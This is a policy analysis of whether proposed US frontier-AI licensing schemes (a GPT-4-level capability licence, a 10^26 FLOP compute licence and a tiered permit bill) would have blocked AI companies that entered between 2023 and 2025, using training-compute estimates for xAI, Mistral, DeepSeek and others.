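# Would a licensing regime have stopped the frontier AI companies that entered between 2023 and 2025?

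## The companies that entered between 2023 and 2025, and the dispute over licensing

A licensing regime for frontier AI requires a company to get a government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models of its day. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged the United States Congress to give an agency the power to issue and revoke such licences. Microsoft published a similar plan soon afterwards, and Senator Josh Hawley included a licence in his framework for AI legislation. Critics answered within days that a licence would mostly protect the companies already in front, especially OpenAI.

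Congress never passed a licensing regime, and over the next two years several new companies set out to build frontier models. A few of them got close. When critics predicted in 2023 that licensing would keep new companies out, they had no particular companies in mind. We can now take each entrant in turn and ask whether a licence would have kept it out. This is still a thought experiment, because a company that needed a licence might have behaved quite differently.

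### What a licence is

Under a licensing regime, an activity is unlawful until an official approves it. This is stricter than registration, reporting or liability. With registration, a company puts its name and some details on a list and then goes ahead. With reporting, it has to tell the government certain facts, such as the results of safety tests, but it doesn't need approval. With liability, it can do as it likes but has to pay afterwards if it causes harm.

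Politicians blur these lines all the time. Hawley described his own plan to Axios in 2023 as closer to a disclosure rule, with "some guardrails in order to get the license", which is partly reporting and partly a licence. The distinction matters because people can favour one tool and reject another. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, goes through the tools one at a time and comes out for transparency and audits and against licensure. (Zhang's subject is what chatbots say, such as misinformation and biased answers, so the verdict carries over only loosely to licences that aim at catastrophic misuse.)

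Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that in 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. To the companies, this must have felt much like waiting for a licence, though Congress had never created a licensing requirement.

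The proposals at issue here mostly resemble a driving licence, which anyone who passes the test can get. A *standards-based licence* of this kind goes to any applicant that meets stated safety and security requirements, however many others already hold one. New York's taxi medallions, by contrast, are capped, so a newcomer has to wait for somebody else to give one up. A standards-based licence can still keep applicants out if the test is hard or expensive enough.

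The other big choice is when a company must get permission. A *development licence* applies before it trains a model, and a *deployment licence* before it releases or sells one. During training, computers process a huge body of text, images and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is this process from start to finish, and a large one takes weeks or months. A company that fails to get a deployment licence has already paid for its training run. Refusing it a development licence would have saved it that money but left it with no model to release.

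Since nobody can measure the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, development licences usually rely on the size of the training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A common estimate for the total is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word-sized pieces of data that the model trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The totals are enormous, so people write them as powers of ten, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

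ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, uses both this total and a rate of computation. Developers would need a training licence above 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need a separate licence above 10^17 FLOP *per second*. The two are easy to confuse, but a data centre running continuously at that speed would take a little over three years to reach the training threshold.

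The last term is *open weights*. "Weights" is roughly another word for parameters, and an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An official who revokes a licence can make a company switch off its own service, but can't remove the copies on other people's machines. Some observers told Axios in 2023 that open models might therefore be the first to suffer under licensing, since a licence probably needs a single point of control.

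### The entrants

Here, *incumbents* are the developers already at the frontier in mid-2023, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. *Entrants* are companies aiming for the frontier that either started up or began training large general-purpose models in 2023 or later. Most of the argument relies on five of these entrants.

| Company | Founded | Country | Founders' previous employers | First large model | Position (late 2026 unless dated) |
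|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | United States | Elon Musk's other companies; Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft | Grok-1 (November 2023) | AI division of SpaceX, under a new name |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | France | Google DeepMind, Meta | Mistral 7B (September 2023), then the much bigger Mistral Large (February 2024) | Independent in late 2025; offers both open-weight and closed models |
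| DeepSeek | July 2023 | China | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | DeepSeek LLM (November 2023) | Independent in 2025; known for open-weight models |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | United States and Israel | OpenAI, Apple | No public release by late October 2026 | Still a research company |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | United States | OpenAI | Inkling (July 2026) | Sells fine-tuning; on its second generation of models |

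Most of the founders came straight from incumbents. The exception is DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran a hedge fund that already owned a large stock of AI chips. If a licensing requirement had taken effect at the start of 2024, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek would already have released a model, while the other two companies would have had to start under the new rules.

**xAI** has changed the most. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in 2026 (Cybernews, *“Super intelligence” fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI*, 2026). It took the name SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October (The Standard, *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, in August and announced on 30 November that it would fold Cursor into its own Grok Build (Business Insider Japan, *AIコーディングの主導権獲得を目指すSpaceX、CursorをGrok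 Buildに改称*, 2026).

The division surprised Wall Street with a quarterly profit in October, but Lebanon24's *أكثر من 100 شركة تنضم إلى برنامج سبيس إكس للذكاء الفائق* attributes the profit to deals for computing power at its Memphis data centres, and adds that observers had thought the unit far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic is among the companies that rent its computers, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026), so the best-known entrant of 2023 now earns part of its revenue from an incumbent. The division's own agent product, Grok Bot, had about 800,000 paying weekly users in October, but Musk wrote on 1 November that serving them cost far too much for the revenue they brought in.

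People on every side of the dispute cite **DeepSeek**, mainly because of R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025 that came close to the best American systems. **Mistral**, based in Paris, set out to build frontier models and gave its early ones away. Because neither company is American, a US development licence would not have directly governed training runs in Hangzhou or Paris, though it might have affected the companies' American customers.

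Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded **Safe Superintelligence** with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, and Gross has since left for Meta, according to Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*. In late August 2026 one of its investors said that a first language model was days away (Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*). The same article reports that the model can update its own weights while it reads, but this claim comes from unnamed experts and is best treated as rumour. On 22 October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still described the company by its funding and its stated aim, "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and named no model. A deployment licence would therefore not have applied to the company for two years, but a development licence could have applied much earlier, depending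 on how much it trained in private.

**Thinking Machines Lab**, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, first released Tinker, a tool that lets customers adapt existing models, and later released a large model of its own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives unusually full figures for that model: 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any given token, and 45 trillion tokens of training data. Using the active parameters in the formula above gives about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The company also says that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed.

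Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data from other companies' open models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A rule that stopped one entrant from publishing its weights could therefore have hindered the next. When Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, it withheld the weights and planned to publish them a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety checks (The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*). No licensing law required this delay. An entrant can evidently tolerate waiting for a tester's approval, at least when the wait is a week and the company picks the tester.

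Yang Zhilin and others founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in Beijing in 2023. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in the United States in 2024, and the company has said it will build frontier open-weight models.

### Three views of what a licence would do

In the week of Altman's hearing, the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* that licensing protects incumbents. OpenAI can afford to comply with the rules, the group argued, but a small rival may not be able to. It added that if duties begin at a certain size, a promising start-up has "no incentive to become larger than a certain arbitrary size". The group also worried that an official who can refuse a licence can put pressure on the applicant, and it wondered whether a conservative search engine would get a licence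 for its chatbot.

Some companies also objected to licensing. IBM called it "an enormous obstacle". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published open image models, told Axios he was wary of a line that allowed "a handful of firms to continue cutting-edge research" and shut out everyone else.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation think tank, told a House subcommittee that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out, an argument the economist George Stigler made in 1971. In his testimony, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) says that eleven developers reached GPT-4's level in 2024. That count is approximate, because the Epoch AI page he cites counts models by the computing power used to train them, which is only a rough measure of ability. It shows that there was entry a licensing regime could have reduced, but not how much would have occurred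 under one.

**Microsoft argued in 2023 that licensing would affect only a handful of very large developers.** It said it wanted to regulate "the small number of AI models that are very advanced in their capabilities" and leave the wider ecosystem alone. It acknowledged that nobody yet had a good definition of "highly capable", and proposed using computing power as a proxy until there was one. Hawley wanted something similar. He told Axios that he didn't want "some hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with", since that would defeat the purpose.

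This answer works well for a university lab or a company that builds an app on someone else's model, but less well for xAI. A company that sets out to reach the frontier is trying to join the small group Microsoft had in mind, and if it succeeds, the licence applies to it. A rule can bind very few developers and still stop the next one, so Microsoft could be right about how many companies a licence affects while Americans for Prosperity is right about who it hurts.

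**Fewer frontier developers would be a benefit.** People who hold this view may accept the critics' prediction and welcome it. The classic version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that predates the licensing debate. In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Taking more care slows a team down, but the winner's level of care determines the chance of a good outcome. Adding teams can raise the danger by giving every team more reason to take less care, and this effect is strongest when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

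Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first. But Coxon asked for coordination between companies and governments, which is different from asking for fewer companies. The model is also of little help in deciding which companies should go. A licence that kept out careful newcomers and left careless incumbents in place might make things worse, even with fewer companies.

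Standards-based licences also pose a practical problem for supporters of this view. Because these licences don't limit the number of holders, they reduce the number of companies only if some applicants fail. Under ControlAI's proposal, some could fail even without a cap, because it would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. Safe Superintelligence could meet every other requirement and still not be allowed to build its one product, superintelligence.

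### Five questions for each company

People's views on whether fewer companies would be better or worse depend on their values and on how dangerous they think the technology is. But whether licensing would have reduced the number of companies is a factual question, and the answer for any one entrant depends on five things.

1. **Did it need a licence?** If its models fell below the threshold, or it trained them outside the country, the matter may end there. A company might also have stayed small on purpose, as Americans for Prosperity feared.
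2. **Could it pay?** The bill includes tests, security, staff and lawyers, and what counts is its size next to the money the company had at the time.
3. **Would it have met the standards?** Money doesn't settle this. Brooks pointed out in 2023 that regulators first had to know what they were measuring, and a company can't prepare for a test that nobody has written.
4. **Could it have waited?** A few months' delay is a nuisance to a company with patient investors, and possibly fatal to one whose model will soon be out of date.
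5. **Would the official have said yes?** Somebody has to judge the application, and that person can be cautious, short of staff or open to pressure.

A company that needed no licence passes at the first question. For one that did, a single "no" to any of the other four is enough to stop it, so small chances of failure can add up. If an entrant had a 90% chance of passing each of the four, and the chances were independent, it would pass them all only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The chances probably aren't independent, since a rich company can both hire better safety staff and wait out a longer delay, and that would raise the figure for companies like xAI.

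## What the proposed licences would have required

Whether licensing would have stopped Thinking Machines depends on which licence the law required. The company used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Inkling, by the rough formula above. If American law had required a licence only above 10^26 FLOP, the company would not have needed one. If the law's duties had started at 10^24 FLOP, it would have had to register the training run and test the model every month, and it might have had to stop partway through to apply for a permit. If the law had covered any model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, the company would almost certainly have needed a licence to release Inkling.

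This report uses three test cases. The *capability licence* applies to general-purpose models as capable as GPT-4. The *compute licence* applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The *tiered permit* is a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a group that worked with Congress on AI safety, wrote in 2024. It imposes light duties from 10^24 FLOP and requires permits for the most capable systems.

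Only the tiered permit comes from a complete legal text. The capability licence is based on a framework that covers licensing in one paragraph, and the compute licence combines the threshold from one document with the requirements from another. Many of the details below are assumptions that fill gaps in these two licences, which could not otherwise be applied to a real company.

This report assumes that all three licences take effect on 1 January 2024, the *test date*. That is early but not absurd. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported in 2023 that Senator Richard Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of that year. But Congress would then have had to pass it immediately, and the Center for AI Policy didn't publish its own bill until March 2024, so the date is mostly a convenience. With a later date, the entrants would have released more of their models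 before the rules began.

Some other assumptions apply to all three:

- The agency opens on the test date with its staff hired and its rules written. No real agency would manage this.
- The courts uphold the law.
- Models released before the test date are exempt, but their successors aren't.
- A development licence covers training in the United States. A deployment licence covers release or sale to people in the United States, wherever the company is based, and publishing a model's weights counts as release.
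- The thresholds stay where they started.

The assumption that the agency was ready to operate favours the entrants, because a half-built agency would probably have been slower and less predictable. The analysis also assumes fixed thresholds, which could help or hurt the entrants depending on whether the agency would have raised or lowered them.

### The capability licence

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed licensing "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes him. The phrase leaves open whether an "effort" is a company, a model or a training run, and where the line falls. The senators liked the idea anyway. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker all supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. (Altman's emphasis had changed by his next appearance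 before Congress, in May 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported him warning that ill-considered regulation could slow down American AI.)

Nine days after the first hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a blueprint by its president, Brad Smith (2023). GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?* summarises the blueprint's five points, one of which included licensing for powerful foundation models, meaning large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, describes the sequence in an edition Microsoft wrote for India as safety and security requirements, then a licence to deploy the model for permitted uses in a *licensed data centre*, then monitoring after release.

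A start-up that rents its computers could have relied on the data centre owner's licence, but a company that builds its own data centre, as xAI did in Memphis, would have needed a licence for it as well as for the model. Microsoft rents out data centres and would presumably have been among the first to get one approved. The capability licence omits the data centre requirement because the senators left it out of their proposal.

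Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework in September 2023. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to maintain risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over what training data they use and how they handle it), and a programme for reporting incidents in which the model did harm. The body could audit any company that applied. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators wanted so that companies could not capture their own regulator.

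The framework would also have required developers to disclose essential facts about their training data and their models' limits, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data needed to check the models' performance. A public database would have listed serious incidents, and people could have sued a company that harmed them. The framework also covers models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, but the test case excludes these because they matter little for companies trying to build the next GPT-4.

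One of the framework's three gaps is that it leaves unclear when a company needs the licence. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* describes a company applying when it develops a model like GPT-4, which suggests a development licence. But a development licence would require comparing a model with GPT-4 before the model exists. The two senators' 2025 bill also applies at the later stage. The text on congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the bill's rules, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) adds that the Department of Energy would run the tests. This report therefore treats the capability licence as a deployment licence, an assumption that the 2025 bill gives some support.

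A second gap is that "e.g., GPT-4" gives an example without defining the threshold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out at the time that key elements needed defining before anyone could license AI firms appropriately. The test case assumes the threshold is the performance of GPT-4, as OpenAI first released it in March 2023, across a range of standard tests. A fixed threshold like this covers more companies every year, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. By 2026, the licence might apply to budget products that match a leading model from 2024.

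Drafters still haven't solved this problem. A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July defines a frontier model as one that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. This definition is closer to what people worry about than resemblance to GPT-4, but a start-up would still struggle to tell whether the law applied to its next model.

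The last gap is that the framework doesn't specify how good the required programmes have to be, or what happens if the tests reveal something alarming. Under the test case's assumptions, any company gets its licence if an audit finds all four programmes working and the tests reveal no severe danger that the company has failed to deal with. An official with a stricter idea of "working" could make the licence much harder to get without changing the framework.

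### The compute licence

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that size to the government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The compute licence would use the same threshold, but developers would need permission for runs above it.

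*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) sets out what a developer must do to get that permission. Several of its 24 listed authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which a critic of licensing might count against it, and others came from universities and think tanks. The paper states that being listed doesn't mean agreeing with every claim. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the proposed duties begin before anyone knows what the model can do. To find such models, the paper suggests starting with training runs that use a very large amount of computing power.

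Anderljung and colleagues treat licensing as one option among several. The main form they consider is a deployment licence, much like the approval a drug company needs before selling a medicine. They think a development licence may also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before its release, a company can use a model internally for months, and some developers may never intend to release theirs.

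To get the development licence, a company could have to show that its security can protect the model from theft, that it keeps a register of safety incidents, and that it assesses the risks before each new training run. During and right after training, the company would test whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biochemical weapon, and whether it is controllable, meaning that it reliably does what its developer or user intends, even when somebody is trying to trick it. Outside experts would check this work. According to the paper, they must have skill, time, money and proper access to the model, because a shallow audit can make people feel safer than they are.

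The results decide how the company may release the model. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four levels:

1. If severe harm is incredibly unlikely, the company can release the model without further restrictions from the frontier rules.
2. If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, the company watches the model closely and keeps its weights away from high-risk parties, perhaps for 12 months.
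3. If some uses are dangerous and others are safe, it releases the model with safeguards, such as checking who its customers are or limiting how they can adapt the model.
4. If it can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it doesn't release the model.

The second level could be awkward for companies like Mistral and DeepSeek, which can't choose who gets a model's weights once they publish them. An inconclusive test alone might therefore delay an open release by a year. After release, the company would keep looking for new dangers, for instance by repeating a lighter version of the assessment every three months, and would need a way to withdraw the model quickly.

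The paper says that licensing is warranted only for the riskiest AI activities, and that imposing it on "present-day AI systems" could create burdens out of proportion to the danger. "Present-day" meant mid-2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available. The caveat is therefore a much stronger objection to the capability licence, which starts at GPT-4, than to a licence that starts at 10^26 FLOP. As of summer 2024, nobody had trained a model that passed that threshold, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024).

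Anderljung and colleagues shared critics' concern about newcomers. They wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, that its designers should actively fight this, and that the government could subsidise smaller organisations to limit their compliance costs. Some drafters in Congress had a similar worry. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, includes a statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". This is only a "sense of Congress", a formal expression of opinion, so it would do little to help an excluded start-up in court. The compute licence leaves out the subsidies because nobody put a figure on them, so it is harsher on entrants than Anderljung and colleagues intended.

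*Frontier AI Regulation* doesn't describe how an application would proceed, so we use *Certified Safe*, which adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. *Certified Safe* sets no threshold, so we again assume 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a start-up is planning a training run above that threshold.

Before training starts, the start-up asks the regulator for a *Training Authorization*. The application gives details of the model, a timetable and an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow during training, and the regulator checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training then goes ahead under supervision. Meanwhile, the regulator lists everything the company must prove before release (the *Certification Basis*), and the company plans an experiment for each item. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator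 checks the results. If they meet the requirements, the company gets instructions for keeping the model safe after release and a *model deployment card*, which sets the legal conditions of release.

The order of these steps matters for a company with little money to spare, because it commits to an expensive training run while the regulator is still deciding what the company will have to prove at the end. Aircraft makers face something similar, but aviation regulators have had decades to learn what to require. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments for each are major unsolved problems. It treats better tests as urgent work needed before such a regime could function, and the test date does not account for that work.

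### The tiered permit

The Center for AI Policy first posted its bill on 11 March 2024 (*Responsible Advanced AI Act*, 2024) and linked it to part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The group promoted the bill again in April in *Model Legislation* (2024), inviting congressional offices to use all or part of the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, then went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB*, and the details below follow his reading. He supports permits for dangerous models in principle, so his complaints about this bill deserve more weight than the usual objections from people who oppose any regulation.

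The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers.

The bill initially classes any system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP as *low-concern* and places no duties on its developer. A system trained with 10^24 FLOP or more is at least *medium-concern*. Its developer must register the training plan in advance, including who is training the model, where, for what purpose and with what maximum computing power. The developer must also test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) listed in the bill, the developer must stop training and report to the agency, because the system now counts as *high-concern* and needs permits. A system is also high-concern if it has an ability that could pose a major security risk, or if it is at or very near the frontier.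 *Extremely high-concern* systems face even stricter rules, but the bill leaves the agency to define them.

Mowshowitz thinks 10^24 FLOP is too low a starting point. *Certified Safe* reports that the computing power used for training has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and at that pace going from 10^24 to 10^26 takes a little over three years. Models might also have reached the bill's 80% benchmark score sooner than the bill's drafters expected. Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90% by mid-2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that *Certified Safe* calls the most widely used benchmark of its day. If the benchmarks in the bill were of similar difficulty, any serious entrant would have reached 80%.

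High-concern systems need four different permits:

- A *hardware permit* covers one specific collection of computers. A company that substantially expands it has to apply again.
- A *training permit* covers one specific system. Adding features that weren't in the original plan requires a new permit.
- A *model weights permit* allows the company to possess one particular set of weights.
- A *deployment permit* allows it to release a final version to a particular set of users. A substantial change to the model or to its users requires another application.

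A company that built a data centre, trained a model and sold it would therefore need four permits. If it doubled the data centre and trained a successor, it would need about four more. xAI was doing roughly this for most of 2024. A company that rented its computers might have left the hardware permit to the computers' owner.

Specialised systems could avoid the full process by using a *fast track* with a form of under two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search engines and image generators. Stability AI might have qualified with its image models, but a company building a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't have. The agency would charge application fees, exempt research, open-source and fast-track applicants from them, and offer support for small businesses. The bill gives no amounts, so the waivers could be worth a lot or almost nothing.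 The bill also exempts models already in use. The test case takes this to cover Grok-1, Mistral 7B and the first DeepSeek LLM, which all came out before the test date, but not the models their makers trained afterwards.

Panels of three human officials, whom the bill calls "AI Judges", would decide each application. The judges would be picked at random and helped by private technical evaluators. They would be expected to decide within 60 days, and a rejected company could go to an appeal board and then to the courts. For a training permit, the panel would consider factors such as the applicant's compute budget, its predictions of the model's capabilities and its plan for halting if those predictions fail. For a deployment permit, it would look for evidence that the model behaves as intended, a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary, and an assessment of catastrophic uses such as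 bioweapons. The agency could also demand outside audits, attempts to break into the company's systems, and insurance.

The panel scores these answers, along with the applicant's resources and reputation, instead of checking them against a fixed list. Mowshowitz wants "a well-defined set of safety and security requirements", and objects that nobody knows from the bill as written what the agency would ask for. The scoring makes the tiered permit only partly a standards-based licence. The number of holders isn't capped, but a company could do everything the bill describes and still not be entitled to a permit.

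The bill has a separate section on open-weight models, which requires the panel to weigh their benefits as well as their risks and forbids automatic refusals. Mowshowitz doubts that this would help. By his count, an open-weight model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, including those on tracing, monitoring and shutting down the model. He thinks the bill would in effect make frontier models with open weights illegal, and that this is right. The bill was evidently meant to be more flexible, and the test case leaves the decision to the panel, as the text does.

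Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Developers would be strictly liable for harm, so an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits for up to a year without asking Congress. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the scheme "abjectly unconstitutional", arguing that it amounts to prior restraint, the legal term for blocking publication in advance. No such law passed, so no court has ruled on his claim.

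The agency would have had 12 months from the test date to define extremely high-concern systems and 30 months to write the requirements for releasing one. Those deadlines fall at the start of 2025 and in the middle of 2026, so for most of the period the agency would have judged entrants under the ordinary high-concern rules.

### The three licences compared

By July 2026, the main bipartisan proposal in the House would have licensed auditors instead of developers. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the bill, as summarised by Representative Trahan's office (2026), a Commerce Department official would register developers and license the outside verifiers. Developers would mainly register, report and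 submit to audits, so the bill isn't one of the test cases.

Of these three proposals, the compute licence makes it easiest for a company to know whether it needs permission, since it can estimate its FLOP before it starts. The company can be much less certain about what it will have to prove. Under the capability licence, even deciding whether it needs permission takes some judgement. The tiered permit has a clear lower threshold and a clear benchmark score, but "at or very near the frontier" is open to argument, and the final score depends heavily on the panel.

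| | Capability licence | Compute licence | Tiered permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4 was in March 2023 | A training run above 10^26 FLOP | Registration from 10^24 FLOP; permits at 80% on a listed benchmark, for a dangerous ability, or near the frontier |
| Stage | Before release | Before training and again before release | Hardware, training, possession of weights, and release |
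| Requirements | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reporting, audits | Security, risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release rules based on risk, monitoring | Monthly tests from 10^24 FLOP; for permits, safety plans, with audits and insurance if the agency asks |
| Room for judgement | Large: what counts as GPT-4's level, and how good the programmes must be | Small on who needs a licence, large on what they must prove | Large: a panel scores each application |
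| Main assumptions | Release stage, fixed GPT-4 line, pass mark | Turning a reporting threshold into a licence; no subsidies | In force before its authors had published it; exemption covers only models released by the test date |

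## Which of the companies would have needed a licence

Of the five entrants, only xAI has clearly trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so it is the only one that would certainly have needed a compute licence. The capability licence would have applied to four of them. The tiered permit would probably have applied to all five, although for Mistral and DeepSeek it would have governed only what they released in the United States. Some of these answers are less certain than others because most developers don't publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders have to estimate it.

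### How much computing power the entrants used

DeepSeek is the easiest to check. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, but according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. This design, a *mixture of experts*, splits much of the model into separate parts and sends each token through a few of them. The inactive parameters do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should leave them out. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

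6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is over three times the level at which the tiered permit's duties begin, and about a thirtieth of the compute licence's threshold. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too high, so a law that relies on this formula has to specify which parameters count.

Another method estimates compute from the hours that the chips ran. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of estimates for a few hundred large models, multiplies those hours by the chip's top speed and assumes that DeepSeek achieved 30% of it. This gives 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7.6 × 10^24 if DeepSeek achieved 50%. All three figures give the same result in the three test cases, but a company close to a threshold might need a licence under one method and not under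 the other.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, labels its estimates by how far off they could be. A "confident" estimate should be right to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. The table below gives the main estimates for xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek.

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Label | Highest threshold passed |
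|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 2.9 × 10^24 | Likely | 10^24 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 10^25 |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | 9.3 × 10^24 | Speculative | 10^24 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 10^25 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Confident | 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Confident | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.2 × 10^24 | Confident | 10^24 |
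| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Confident | 10^26 |
| Grok-4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | No label; "significant uncertainty" | 10^26 |

The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. The estimate for Mistral Large starts with a report that the company spent less than €20 million on training. At €1.90 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, that buys about 10.5 million hours, and the estimate also depends on an assumption about how hard the chips worked. For Grok-1.5, *Compute-intensive models* takes the geometric mean of the figures for Grok-1 and Grok-2. The Grok-3 figure relies on the size of xAI's cluster, 100,000 H100s, and on the company's statement that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much computing power as Grok-2. For Grok-4, Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

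Even so, the errors rarely change who needs a licence. Grok-2's training compute could be three times the estimate and still fall just short of 10^26, while Grok-3's could be a third of the estimate and still exceed it. Mistral Large 2 is less certain, because its training compute would be 2.1 × 10^26 if the estimate were ten times too low, but an error that large seems very unlikely. At the price assumed for Mistral Large, a run of that size would have cost about €380 million, and Mistral had reportedly spent under €20 million on the previous model five months earlier.

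When a company gives a model's parameter count but not its token count, the formula still gives the number of tokens the model would have needed to reach 10^26 FLOP. Mistral AI announced Mistral Large 3 with 41 billion active parameters, so it would have had to train the model on about 400 trillion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek reports using a little over 32 trillion for its V4 models in *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to do 10^26 operations at 40% of their top speed. *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 52 billion active parameters for the company's November 2026 model, which would have needed about 320 trillion tokens. Neither model can plausibly have crossed the compute licence's threshold.

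DeepSeek has also stayed below the threshold. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 49 billion active parameters, which puts its training compute at roughly 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. After three years of building frontier models, DeepSeek had apparently used less than a tenth of the compute that would require a licence.

### The first company above 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP. The first developer to need a licence under that compute threshold would therefore have been xAI, a company less than two years old, ahead of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This makes sense because xAI started late and was trying to catch up by spending more on chips.

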